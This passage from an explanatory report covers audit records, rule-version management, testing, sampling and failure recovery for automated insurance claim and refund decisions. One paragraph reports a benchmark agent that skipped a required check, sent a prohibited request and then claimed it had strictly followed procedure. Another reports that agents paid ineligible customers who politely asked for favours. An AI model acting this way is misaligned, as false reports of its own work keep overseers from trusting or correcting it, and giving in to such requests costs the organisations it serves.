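The court let UnitedHealth withhold the code because the remaining claims concern the company's promise that clinicians would make the decisions, and the code wouldn't show whether they did. The data and rules could well be relevant in a lawsuit alleging that a model was inaccurate or discriminatory, so an insurer shouldn't treat this order as permission to discard them.

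An investigator can use the version numbers and dates in an approval record to find the policy, training and board approval that applied on the day of the decision. The record itself can't include a bonus scheme or a review board's minutes, and most of what the court ordered wouldn't be in any patient's file.

Old records can take a long time to collect. Hilton (2026), in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*, reports that UnitedHealth missed its first deadline while gathering files that went back nearly nine years, although it had reviewed more than 40,000 documents. The court then gave the company until May 6 to identify the staff involved in 300 cases (*Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026). If every record names its reviewer, an insurer can find most of those names with one database search, though tracing former employees will take longer.

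nH Predict isn't generative AI, its maker Optum said in Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. A record of its use would therefore need the patient details entered, the predicted length of stay and what the staff did with that prediction.

### What patients can obtain without suing

The ERISA claims rules entitle patients in private employers' plans to free copies, on request, of documents the plan relied on and anything "submitted, considered, or generated" while deciding the claim, even if nobody relied on it. That would probably include a software recommendation that the physician rejected, and might include the log of pages opened.

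A plan can't avoid this duty by filing the material elsewhere. An insurer refused to give a claimant the recording of a phone call because it was made for "quality assurance purposes". The U.S. Department of Labor (2021) replied in a letter to the claimant's lawyer that this purpose supported disclosure, because the rules also cover evidence that a plan followed its own safeguards.

Under the department's FAQs, a plan that relied on an internal rule to deny a claim must also provide the rule on request, even if an outside company wrote it and considers it proprietary. The plan doesn't have to disclose the data used to develop the rule. If the patient asks, the plan must name any medical expert it consulted on the denial, not just the expert's employer.

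An employer plan may therefore have to give a patient the kind of rules that UnitedHealth could withhold in *Lokken*. The ERISA rules don't cover Medicare Advantage benefits, so the *Lokken* families couldn't use them. It is unclear how the ERISA rules apply to a trained model, which may have no written rule to hand over.

Patients can't see other people's claim files, so they can rarely show from their own records that a denial was part of a pattern. They also may not be able to see the contract between the employer and its claims administrator, which might reveal how the administrator earns its fees. Mondaq's *ERISA Document Disclosure* describes an appeals court ruling that one ERISA provision didn't require Netflix to disclose such contracts.

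### What regulators can inspect

A Texas law passed in 2025 lets the state's insurance commissioner audit and inspect an insurer's use of automated systems in coverage reviews "at any time". Denial notices must give the main reasons, the clinical basis and the source of the screening criteria.

Texas bans even partly automated denials, and its definition of automated systems includes those that only recommend a decision. A record showing that software recommended a denial could therefore be evidence of a violation. If an insurer left the recommendation out of the record, an inspector could still find it in the software's logs.

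Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 would have given its commissioner a similar power, but it doesn't appear to have become law. FastDemocracy's *HB 3675* (2026) lists no action after a referral to the House Rules Committee in February, and the bill is missing from the Oklahoma Insurance Department's *2026 Statute and Rule Changes* (2026). The bill didn't explicitly require insurers to keep records, but Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions* points out that the inspection power would effectively have forced them to. The same reasoning applies to the Texas law.

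According to National Law Review, Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of prior authorization denials made with AI's help. Each record there therefore needs a field for whether AI was involved. From January 2027, insurers in Colorado must tell the state how they keep audit information and how people oversee denials, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026).

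Under amendments to a failed Louisiana bill, published by the state legislature, any denial to which AI materially contributed would have been presumed invalid unless the insurer could prove that it had reached the decision independently through documented clinical judgment. An insurer with poor records would have lost such disputes even when its denials were medically correct.

### How much is too much?

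Storage costs are a weak reason to keep less in an approval record. If an insurer decides 10,000 claims a day and saves a two-megabyte chart with each, it adds about 7.3 terabytes a year, which fits on a single large disk. Privacy is a better reason, because someone could steal or misuse any extra copy of a chart. The insurer can store each version of a chart once and have the approval record point to it.

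Access to an approval record should depend on a person's job. A payment clerk needs the amount and the approval but not the diagnosis. A reviewer needs the charts of her assigned patients, while an auditor can often work with a sample without names. The system should log everyone who opens a record, including administrators.

The insurer also has to limit how it uses the records. Maryland bars the use of patient data for anything beyond the intended coverage review, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. An insurer there that wanted to train a new model on old approval records would need to check whether training counts as a separate purpose.

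Recording review times protects patients but also monitors staff. Reliable times could help settle the dispute over whether Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial. But if managers turn review times into a speed target, reviewers will rush, and if they set a minimum time, reviewers may leave files open while doing something else. Recording the start time, end time and pages opened is usually enough, without capturing keystrokes or screens. Managers should look for patterns over many cases rather than judge single reviews, since two minutes may be plenty for a duplicate bill.

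### Keeping records and preventing changes

An insurer should keep its records for at least the longest period the law requires for that type of plan. Disputes can last longer than expected. Patients in employer plans have at least 180 days to file a first appeal. UMR's disputed drug test denials began in 2015, and the order to compensate patients came ten years later. In *Lokken*, some of the required documents date from January 2017, and the court expected in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) that the case would be ready for trial around December 2027.

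One compromise is to keep the decision log for a decade or more and delete the chart copies sooner, once the law allows. This makes old decisions harder to reconstruct, so the insurer should at least keep the pages the reviewer cited. It must stop routine deletion of anything relevant when it expects a lawsuit or an investigation.

Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry. If Dr. A types the wrong page number, she should add a dated correction and leave the original visible. The people who decide claims shouldn't administer the log, for the same reason they shouldn't send the payments.

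A cryptographic hash makes secret changes detectable. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing even one digit of the file produces a different code. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one, altering an old entry means it no longer matches the hash stored in the next. An administrator with full control could recalculate every later hash, so the insurer should send the latest one to an outside auditor each day. The auditor can then detect a changed record without seeing a patient's chart.

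A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. If Dr. A falsely writes that she read the whole chart, only the automatic log of pages opened will show that she didn't.

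## How should rule changes reach the automated system?

A payer should give every rule a start date and an end date, and have a named expert approve each change before software applies it. It should keep the old version for cases that still fall under it. Ordinary code should choose the version based on the date of the treatment or purchase. Language models can help people read new policies, but in recent tests they often missed a rule or applied the wrong version.

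### What changes, and how often

Medicare's code-pair edits change every quarter. Each edit names two codes that a clinic shouldn't normally bill together for one patient on one day. Medicare pays the first code and denies the second unless the clinic adds a modifier that justifies both, according to CMS's *Medicare NCCI Procedure to Procedure (PTP) Edits*. The April 2026 update added more than 3,750 pairs, deleted more than 4,800 and set 121 new limits on the units a provider may bill per day, as Revenue Cycle Advisor's *April 2026 NCCI edit files now available* (2026) reports. CMS revises the manual that explains these edits only once a year, so a payer may have to interpret a new pair before the manual explains it.

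Diagnosis codes change each October, with a further update in April. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released* (2026) lists 190 new codes, 30 deletions and four revisions for October 2026. Even a short list can affect many claims. For example, three codes that specify the side of the body are replacing the usual code for the most common cause of heel pain (Physicians Practice, 2026). If an insurer covers a certain heel injection only when the claim has the old code, the software would deny every correctly coded claim from October 1, even though nobody had changed the coverage rule. Each update therefore has to include a search for rules that mention a deleted code.

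Other rules have no shared schedule. Medicare revises its national and local coverage policies one at a time, an insurer can rewrite its own medical criteria, and a hospital's contract may change when it comes up for renewal. Scheduled updates can also include local decisions. Iowa Medicaid's bulletin on the October 2025 codes included a list of codes it had decided not to cover, and a claims system that loaded only the national file would have missed those exclusions. A shop or finance department can change its refund or expense policy at any time, sometimes just by email, so these changes are probably the easiest to overlook.

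### From notice to working rule

CMS gives its contractors about three months' notice of new edits. It issued the *Quarterly Update to the National Correct Coding Initiative (NCCI) Procedure-to-Procedure (PTP) Edits* (2026) on June 30 for edits that took effect on October 1. Test files were due around July 31 and final files around August 14.

To detect changes reliably, a payer needs a named person to watch each source and compare the whole set of documents with the previous set. In *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026), AI models built customer support agents from company documents and updated them over six rounds of policy changes. One model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, looked for changes by filtering documents by modification date. It missed newly added files, and its agent's results dropped sharply.

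Someone then has to turn the notice into a precise statement, such as "from April 1, pay for up to three units a day", with examples of claims that should pass and fail. A named expert approves the statement and the examples. But experts can disagree. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), two pairs of claims experts applied the same insurance rules to the same cases, and each pair agreed on about 91% of judgments. For a rule that can deny claims, a second expert should interpret the notice independently, and the policy owner should settle any differences before anyone writes code.

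UMR allegedly used diagnosis lists to decide emergency room claims, although the legal test is based on symptoms. Software could apply that misinterpretation consistently and still wrongly deny a patient whose chest pain turned out to be heartburn. An expert required to supply example claims might well have thought of that patient.

Versions of a coded rule need start and end dates that leave no gaps or overlaps between them. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for checking medical bills in which each release of the rules includes its start date and excludes its end date, so no day belongs to two releases. The software decides a case only if exactly one release matches the treatment date. In the paper's invented catalog, the limit on blood draws rises from two to three on January 1, 2025,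 so three draws break the rule on December 31 but not on the next day.

Before releasing a rule change, the payer should run the old and new versions on the same past claims and examine every kind of claim whose outcome changes. The test should include the last day of the old rule and the first day of the new one. It should also include denials that people successfully appealed, since these could have exposed the problem with UMR's drug test policy.

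A payer can't phase in an official change by applying the April rule to 5% of claims and the March rule to the rest, because the March rule is now wrong for new treatment. It can instead let the software decide 5% of the affected claims on its own and send the rest to people. If that is too much work, it can release the software's approvals and have people check only the denials.

When a rule changes, the payer has to keep the earlier version. CMS includes every version of its code-pair edits since January 1, 1996, in the current file, so a contractor can still look up a deleted edit for an old claim.

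### Which date counts?

If a clinic treats a patient on March 28 and the software processes the claim on April 5, the March rule normally applies. CMS's *April 2026 Bi-Annual Update of the International Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision* (2025) sets an effective date of April 1 for diagnosis codes and specifies that this means the date of service.

CMS set the implementation date for that update at April 6, so a contractor's software might still have only the old codes on April 5. A claim for treatment on April 2 would then run into the opposite problem. Loading the new version early and choosing the version by date of service avoids both errors.

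For hospital stays, CMS instead assigns diagnosis codes by the date of discharge, so a patient admitted on March 28 and discharged on April 3 falls under the April codes. Using the admission date would be a mistake, even though it resembles a date of service.

The original treatment date also determines which rule applies to corrections and appeals. Under CMS's *Update to Several Sections of the Internet-Only Manual (IOM) Publication (Pub.) 100-04* (2026), a new unit limit doesn't apply to earlier services unless CMS makes it retroactive. CMS doesn't directly address corrected claims there, but the same principle implies that a March claim resubmitted in April isn't subject to the April limit. The next table uses invented figures, with a limit of two units through March 31 and three from April 1. The clinic has billed three units for March 28.

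| What happens to the claim | Limit that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The software processes it on April 5 | Two | The software denies the whole line, not just the third unit |
| The clinic corrects the count to two on April 20 | Two | The claim passes |
| The clinic corrects a wrong treatment date to April 1 | Three | The claim passes |
| The clinic appeals in May | Two | For some limits, the reviewer may pay for all three units |
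| CMS makes the new limit retroactive to March 1 | Three | The contractor should reopen the claim if the clinic asks |

On appeal, Medicare's contractors must follow limits based on law or binding policy, but they may approve units above other limits if the clinic coded the units correctly and the patient needed them. An appeal can therefore succeed even if the software applied the right version of the limit.

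The clinic that treated both knees could need this kind of correction. For some procedures, CMS requires one line with modifier 50, which means "both sides", and denies two lines marked RT (right) and LT (left). The clinic can resubmit the claim, or the contractor can correct the modifier when it reopens the case.

When new code-pair edits arrive, CMS tells contractors not to search their files for past claims to pay or payments to recover, but to adjust any claims that come to their attention. This saves a great deal of work, but a clinic that doesn't notice a mistaken denial loses the money. If the denial came from a unit limit, the clinic can't bill the patient either. A private payer that knows its own update was faulty should find and reprocess the affected claims.

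For refunds and expenses, the company has to choose which date determines the rules that apply and write it into the policy. The purchase date is the natural choice for a refund, because the customer bought under the terms in force that day. For travel, the booking date may be fairer than the date of the stay. If a hotel limit falls from $250 to $200 on April 1, an employee who booked a nonrefundable $240 room in March followed the rules, even if the trip is in May.

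Some rule changes need a field for transitional exceptions as well as a start date. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes a Korean decree on the status of small and medium-sized firms that keeps an old position in force for a time after the new rule begins. Software that switched to the new text on the start date would get the cases still under the old position wrong.

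### Coded rules or a model that reads the policy?

A coded rule is consistent, but someone has to write and maintain it. A language model can use a new policy as soon as someone replaces the policy document, but it is less reliable, especially when the policy is long or has changed.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 65 office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, including tasks in insurance, medical billing and finance. The researchers altered the approvers, limits and deadlines for each task, so an agent had to read the handbook rather than rely on a familiar policy. In July 2026, the best model met every requirement in 36.2% of attempts. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, which also ranks models on the handbook test, now lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 52.3%. Progress is fast, but the best agent still misses at least one requirement in almost half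 of its attempts.

In June, the leading models' scores roughly doubled when the scoring allowed one missed requirement. That requirement was often an important control, such as an approval or a hold. In one task, the handbook prohibited sending an insurer lab results more than six months old. The result on file was one day too old, but Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file, then reported that it had strictly followed the procedure. Panavas and colleagues favor enforcing hard controls in code outside the model.

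Models also tend to apply new rules to old cases, which is the mistake a payer has to avoid with the March 28 claim. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which laws governed Chinese civil cases around the introduction of a new Civil Code in 2021. The models scored above 70% when the new law applied and below 25% when the old law did. Applying newer law to older cases accounted for 69% to 94% of each model's errors, after weighting. Yet the models identified which version a provision came from at least 88% of the time, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. A hint about the timing rules raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%. Most medical claims are easier than these lawsuits because a single date usually determines which version of the rules applies.

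It is much better to have ordinary code select the version of the rules before the model reads anything. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested this on questions about earlier versions of German law. The software extracted the date from the question and gave the model only provisions valid on that date. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached the correct outcome 81% of the time, compared with 35% from memory and 64% with web search. Web search did worse on older cases, probably because it favors recent pages.

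This filter depends on the payer's list of versions being complete, and a model may not notice a missing entry. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had models check whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations when it had only the two documents. When it also received an incomplete record that listed the old standard as still in force, it caught only one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. Warning the models that the record might be incomplete restored most of the catches for both but also brought back false alarms. A payer should therefore check its list against the official notices itself.

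Devanathan and colleagues tested airline support agents, a case closer to refunds. The agents all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and correctly handled 34% to 55% of requests governed by a changed rule, depending on their design. Agents that searched the original documents did 11 to 13 points worse on changed rules than on new ones. For other agents, the builders had rewritten the policies as current notes, instructions or a linked database, which removed most outdated versions. The gap for those agents was only 3 to 7 points.

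In another part of the experiment, the researchers deleted the clause naming the team responsible for a certain type of request. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every such request and sent customers to a team mentioned only in a retired note. A request that the policy doesn't cover should count as an exception and go to a person. Even when agents had the right rule, they didn't always follow it. When ineligible airline customers politely asked for a favor, roughly nine in ten agents paid money the airline didn't owe.

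The two methods can also work together. Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026), in *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, use a language model to turn each insurance plan's coverage document into coded rules. Software applies the rules and shows the relevant passages to a human reviewer, who makes the decision. They report a 44% lower cost of running the model and a 4.5% improvement in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Coding the rules also makes approval more meaningful, because an expert can check a rule once and know how the software will apply it. If a model interpreted the policy afresh for each case, the expert would have no way to approve its thousands of future readings in advance.

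However, coded rules don't make the rest of a decision reliable. Hölter and colleagues compared their prototype with models that received both releases and did all the checks themselves. On 36 invented cases, two of the four small models did better in the prototype and two did worse. The models still had to interpret the clinical notes, and the prototype rejected some correct judgments because the model hadn't quoted valid evidence.

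### When to pause automatic denials

After some changes, a payer should keep approving claims automatically but send every denial under the new rule to a person until the expert has reviewed the first cases. It should do this when:

- the change adds a reason to deny claims or tightens a limit
- the experts disagreed about the text, or the text leaves a gap
- the change is retroactive or has transitional exceptions
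- the change deletes codes that other rules use
- denials rise well above the number predicted by the test on past claims.

The pause is especially useful for coding rules. CMS classifies denials from its code-pair edits and unit limits as coding denials, not medical necessity denials. If a private insurer classifies denials from its own edits the same way, most state laws on medical denials won't require a clinician to review them, although some states now require a person to review downcoding. A faulty edit could then deny thousands of claims before a person reads any of them.

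Reviewing the first 50 denials would cost $200 at $4 each. If the expert finds a wrong one, the payer should extend the pause and check whether the rule caused the error. Even if all 50 are right, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, so the payer should keep sampling after it lifts the pause. Deleting an edit or raising a limit usually needs no pause, because it can only turn denials into approvals, and the ordinary random sample can catch wrong approvals.

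## How are review points tested?

A payer has to test the software, the escalation rule and the reviewers separately, because one overall accuracy figure can't show which of them is failing. The payer should start with old cases, then run the software on live cases without letting its decisions take effect, then let the software decide a small share of live cases. After full release, the payer has to keep checking random samples for as long as the system runs.

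### One average, three possible failures

The software's error rate is the share of its proposed decisions that are wrong before anyone reviews them. A good escalation rule sends most of those errors to a person, so the payer should measure the share of errors it sends. The payer should also measure the share of the errors reaching reviewers that they correct, which is r in the break-even formula, and count the correct decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones.

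The table compares three invented processes. Each decides 10,000 cases and escalates 1,200 of them.

| | Weak software | Weak rule | Weak reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the software makes | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the rule escalates | 360 (90%) | 22 (22%) | 90 (90%) |
| Errors the reviewers correct | 320 (89%) | 20 (91%) | 20 (22%) |
| Errors that remain | 80 | 80 | 80 |

All three processes are 99.2% accurate, but they need different fixes. Training the reviewers would do little for the process with the weak rule, because 78 of its 80 remaining errors never reach them. That rule is not much better than chance, since 1,200 randomly chosen cases would contain about 12 of the errors. The process with weak software depends most on its reviewers, and all 400 errors would get through on a day without them.

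The average can also hide who the errors affect. If 500 of the 10,000 decisions are denials and all 80 remaining errors are wrong denials, then 16% of the denials are wrong.

### Replaying old cases

In a replay test, the payer runs the software on closed cases and compares its answers with the recorded decisions. This is fast, harms nobody and lets the payer include many rare cases. The payer has to restore each file to its state on the day of the decision, or the software might read an appeal letter that later exposed a mistake. Replay suits refund agents less well, because an agent may ask the customer a question that the original worker never asked and the old transcript doesn't answer.

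Past human decisions are an imperfect standard for testing a model. In the warranty study by Mo and colleagues, the trained model matched the company's records in 81.5% of valid answers, and in 92.0% when the researchers kept only cases with clear, consistent records. Some of the model's apparent errors were faults in the records. The clear cases were probably also easier, since the untrained models did better on them too.

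Errors in past decisions can even make worse software score higher. UMR allegedly denied every claim for certain drug tests. In a replay of those claims, software that copied every denial would outscore software that paid the valid claims.

A better answer key comes from two qualified people who decide each test case independently, without seeing the original decision, the software's answer or each other's. Lieberthal and colleagues used part of this method. Two pharmacists each gave 200 scores to a model's work on 20 synthetic claims. Their averages were close, at 4.01 and 4.22 out of 5, but on 38 of the 200 items (19%) their scores differed by at least two points. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53. Scores from one pharmacist alone would not have shown how much the results depended on the reviewer.

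A third reviewer settled disagreements without seeing the first two scores. About 60% of the disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether an injury was moderate or major. The pharmacists could see the answers they were grading, so automation bias may have made them agree with the model too often.

If the experts still disagree after discussion, the payer should record the case as unclear instead of forcing an answer, and check whether the escalation rule would have sent it to a person. Outside evidence can settle some disputed cases. *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests supplementing expert consensus with additional laboratory tests or patients' later outcomes, and a payer could similarly obtain a missing chart or card record.

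### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the software runs on incoming cases, but its decisions don't take effect. People decide the cases as before, and the payer later compares their decisions with the software's. Unlike replay, shadow mode exposes the software to current forms, scanning faults and new billing codes.

Reviewers shouldn't see the software's answers during this stage. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital evaluation that hid the AI's output from radiologists and other clinicians, which kept it from influencing their decisions. The team used the results to help choose the system's settings.

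Shadow mode is especially useful for testing the escalation rule if people still decide every case, because the payer then has a human decision even on cases the rule would have left to the software. After release, people no longer decide most of those cases. A second reviewer should examine the cases where the software and the person disagreed, and a random sample where they agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

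But shadow mode can't show how reviewers will behave once they see the recommendations. Similarly, *High Time for Pathology AI* argues that a silent trial can test accuracy, speed and technical reliability but can't directly establish that the software saves pathologists time. There is also little agreement on how to run such trials, even in medicine. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found huge variation in methods and a lack of clear guidelines.

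### A small release with limits

Next, the software decides a small share of cases for real, within low spending limits. The payer should choose these cases at random from all those the software may eventually handle. If the payer picks easy ones, the results will look better than those of the full release.

Good early results aren't enough, as Amsterdam's welfare fraud model shows. The city consulted academics and welfare recipients, and it corrected the model after early tests found ethnic bias. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, the model was still biased in a live pilot and no more effective than the city's caseworkers.

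*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting the stopping criteria before a limited release. Suppose an insurer tolerates errors in 1% of automatic approvals and checks the first 300. It could decide to stop the release if it finds seven errors. It would then stop needlessly about 3% of the time if the true error rate is 1%, and would stop about 80% of the time if the rate is 3%. Without a number fixed in advance, a team can usually find reasons not to count some of the errors. For denials, one wrong decision might be enough to stop.

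The small release is also the first real test of the reviewers, who now see the software's recommendations. The insurer can hide the recommendation in a random half of the escalated cases and compare how many errors reviewers find in each half. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which gives a similar sequence of stages for safety-critical control software, allows full release only after the team has tested its monitoring and its ability to return to the old system.

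### How many cases are enough?

After release, the payer relies on a random sample to estimate the error rate among the cases that the rule doesn't escalate.

Suppose the payer checks 300 such cases and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of drawing 300 correct cases in a row would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%. When a sample has no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives approximately the same bound. If 8,800 cases a day go through without review, a 1% bound means there could be up to about 88 errors a day.

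One error in the 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. A single error therefore doesn't prove that the system has failed, but the payer should still find out what caused it.

The same formula gives the number of cases needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error:

| True error rate | Cases to check | Cost at $4 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $236 |
| 1% | 299 | $1,196 |
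| 0.5% | 598 | $2,392 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $11,980 |

These numbers barely depend on how many cases the payer handles, so a small insurer needs almost as large a sample as a big one. They hold only if the person checking the sample notices every error. If that person misses half of them, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is probably below 2%. The payer should therefore have two people check at least part of the sample independently. It also needs a new sample whenever the model or its instructions change, because the old one came from a different system.

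A random sample can also show whether a rule for choosing cases works. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag risky requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed the Universal Credit benefit. Staff also examine a random control group. In 2024/25, the model was around three times as effective as the random sample at identifying fraud risk, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. As with other fraud flags, most of the people it selects may still be honest.

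### Denials, large amounts and groups

A general sample contains few of the cases that matter most. If 4% of automatic decisions are denials, a sample of 300 decisions includes about 12 denials. Even if all 12 are right, up to 22% of denials could be wrong. To lower that limit to 1%, the payer needs to check a separate sample of about 300 denials and find no errors.

An organization that samples equal numbers of approvals and denials must weight the results by each group's share of all decisions. Suppose 4% of decisions are denials, and the organization finds errors in 1% of 300 approvals and 10% of 300 denials. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 5.5%, but the weighted rate for all decisions is about 1.4%. The 10% figure should still be reported separately, because the weighted average hides the high error rate among denials.

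Large payments need their own sample. One wrong $30,000 payment costs as much as a thousand wrong $30 refunds, yet a sample of 300 cases could easily miss it. The payer can check every automatic payment above a certain amount, or make a case's chance of selection proportional to its value.

The payer should also compare how often the process wrongly denies patients or customers in different groups, for example by age, disability, language or district. This is a better test of fairness than overall denial rates, which may differ because the groups request different treatments. The comparison should cover all three steps, since the software could treat two groups equally while reviewers correct more errors for one of them.

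These comparisons require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4%, a payer has to check about 1,140 cases in each group. For smaller groups, it can combine several months of cases or replay the same case with only the patient's name or postcode changed. Replaying a case takes little effort, but it can't reveal unfairness that comes from differences in the records themselves.

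The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. An internal DWP analysis of a fraud detection system found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department said it had no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. A payer can more easily defend such a judgment if it decides before the test how large a difference it will accept.

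### Planting known errors

Checking a sample of processed cases reveals errors that got through, but the people checking may miss some. A payer can measure reviewers directly by adding cases with known errors to the reviewers' ordinary queue.

Airports already test baggage screeners by projecting images of guns or explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Screeners who spot a fake image learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain.

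The best numbers on testing reviewers with planted cases come from medicine. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Only about 1% of the mammograms in the queue showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 images in one session, knowing it was a study in which cancer was common, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in daily work were found by all six.

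The two settings differed in more than how often cancer appeared, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But people also missed rarer targets more often in a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*: 7% of targets that appeared half the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time. A training exercise full of wrong denials would therefore overstate the share of errors reviewers catch at work.

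Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but they were no worse at telling targets from other items. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Small studies reported the largest effects, which suggests that publication bias may have inflated the average. If the same holds for claims, teaching reviewers more medicine won't make them more willing to report rare problems.

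Planting errors can help reviewers catch more errors, as well as measure how many they catch, but only for the kinds of error planted. Becker and colleagues had students search for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, 50 planted targets among 150 ordinary screens raised detection on the ordinary screens from about 69% to 74%. In another, students whose planted screens contained only one of the two letters got no better at finding the other. An insurer that planted only denials that overlooked therapy notes might train its reviewers to look only for therapy notes.

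The planted screens were also a quarter of those the students saw, a far larger share than an insurer could practically plant. At 1% of the queue, planted cases will probably measure reviewers' performance without improving it much. Planting more often risks more false alarms, which for a claims reviewer means overturning correct decisions. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven methods one research group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

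The direction of these results probably applies to claims better than the percentages do. Searching an image is different from reading a patient's chart, and wrong denials may be more common than cancers. The federal review of Medicare Advantage found that 13% of prior authorization denials were wrong. The error rate in small automatic refunds could well be below 1%, so the effect should be stronger there.

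A payer can build planted cases from old files with a confirmed answer, changing the names and inserting one realistic error. It should:

- block any payment or letter that would result from them
- include correct cases, so that a reviewer can't score well by overturning everything
- tell reviewers that it plants cases, but not which ones
- exclude the planted cases from its ordinary statistics.

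Tests with planted errors estimate a team's catch rate more precisely than one reviewer's, because the team's results cover more errors. A reviewer who catches seven of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 35% to 93%. For a team that catches 70 of 100, the range is about 60% to 79%.

### When to tighten review

Samples and planted cases take time, so the payer also needs daily measures that give an earlier warning. The useful ones are how often reviewers overturn the software, how long they take, how old the waiting cases are and what share of cases the rule escalates. Each can mislead on its own:

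| Change | Possible problem | Harmless explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers overturn fewer decisions | They have stopped checking | The software has improved | Planted errors |
| Reviewers overturn more decisions | The software has become worse | The rule now selects doubtful cases better | Random sample of cases not escalated |
| Reviews become faster | Reviewers skip documents | Simpler cases or a better screen layout | Log of pages opened |
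| The queue's average age falls | Staff close easy cases and leave hard ones | The team has caught up | Age of the oldest cases |
| The rule escalates fewer cases | A new model is overconfident | The software handles more cases correctly | Random sample of cases not escalated |

A stable overturn rate can also be misleading. If the software makes more errors while reviewers become less careful, the rate may stay the same.

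A trigger should state the measure, the normal range, the period and the response. Suppose reviewers normally overturn 8% of 1,200 escalated cases a day. On most days, the rate will vary by chance between about 6.4% and 9.6%, so two days in a row outside that range deserve attention. For a single rule that escalates 40 cases a day, the same calculation gives a range of 0% to about 17%. For such a rule, the payer should use weekly or monthly totals to avoid reacting to noise.

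When a trigger fires, the payer can double the random sample, raise the confidence threshold for the affected type of case and send more planted errors to its reviewers. It should do this before it knows the cause, since a few days of extra review cost much less than a month of wrong denials. But tighter review lengthens the queue, so the payer needs spare reviewers.

There is little evidence on where to set these triggers. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of medical AI, found limited direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use. A payer will have to start with its own figures from shadow mode and adjust the ranges as it learns which alarms pointed to real problems.

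## What should happen when the automation fails?

A payer should first find out whether its system has stopped deciding cases or is deciding them wrongly. An outage leaves cases waiting, so the payer needs a substitute for the system, a restart and a way to clear the queue. If the fault was silent, the payer also needs a look-back, a search through past decisions for those the fault may have affected, because the wrong decisions look finished.

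### Why a restart isn't always enough

Staff usually notice an outage quickly because payments stop, but a silent fault can last for months because the system keeps running at its normal speed.

Suppose nobody updates the heel injection rule when its diagnosis code disappears on October 1. The software wrongly denies 60 correctly coded requests and claims a day until someone notices on the evening of October 20. Correcting the rule that night prevents new wrong denials starting October 21 but does not reverse the 1,200 already made. At the 11.5% appeal rate seen in Medicare Advantage, people would appeal only 138 of them.

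The order of recovery is the same for both kinds of failure, but the work differs:

| Step | Outage | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the affected action | Disconnect the failed system | Switch off the faulty denials or payments |
| Keep urgent cases moving | Take urgent treatment requests by phone | Recheck denials of urgent treatment first |
| Preserve evidence | Save the queue and the list of confirmed payments | Save the faulty rule, model version and logs before fixing anything |
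| Use a fallback | Paper, another supplier or simple fixed rules | The last sound version of the rule, if it still applies, or people |
| Find affected cases | Look for unfinished and half-finished cases | Search every decision since the system last worked correctly |
| Correct them | Finish each case once | Reopen wrong denials and recover wrong payments |
| Tell people | Give a realistic date and extend their deadlines | Explain the mistake and what the payer will do about it |
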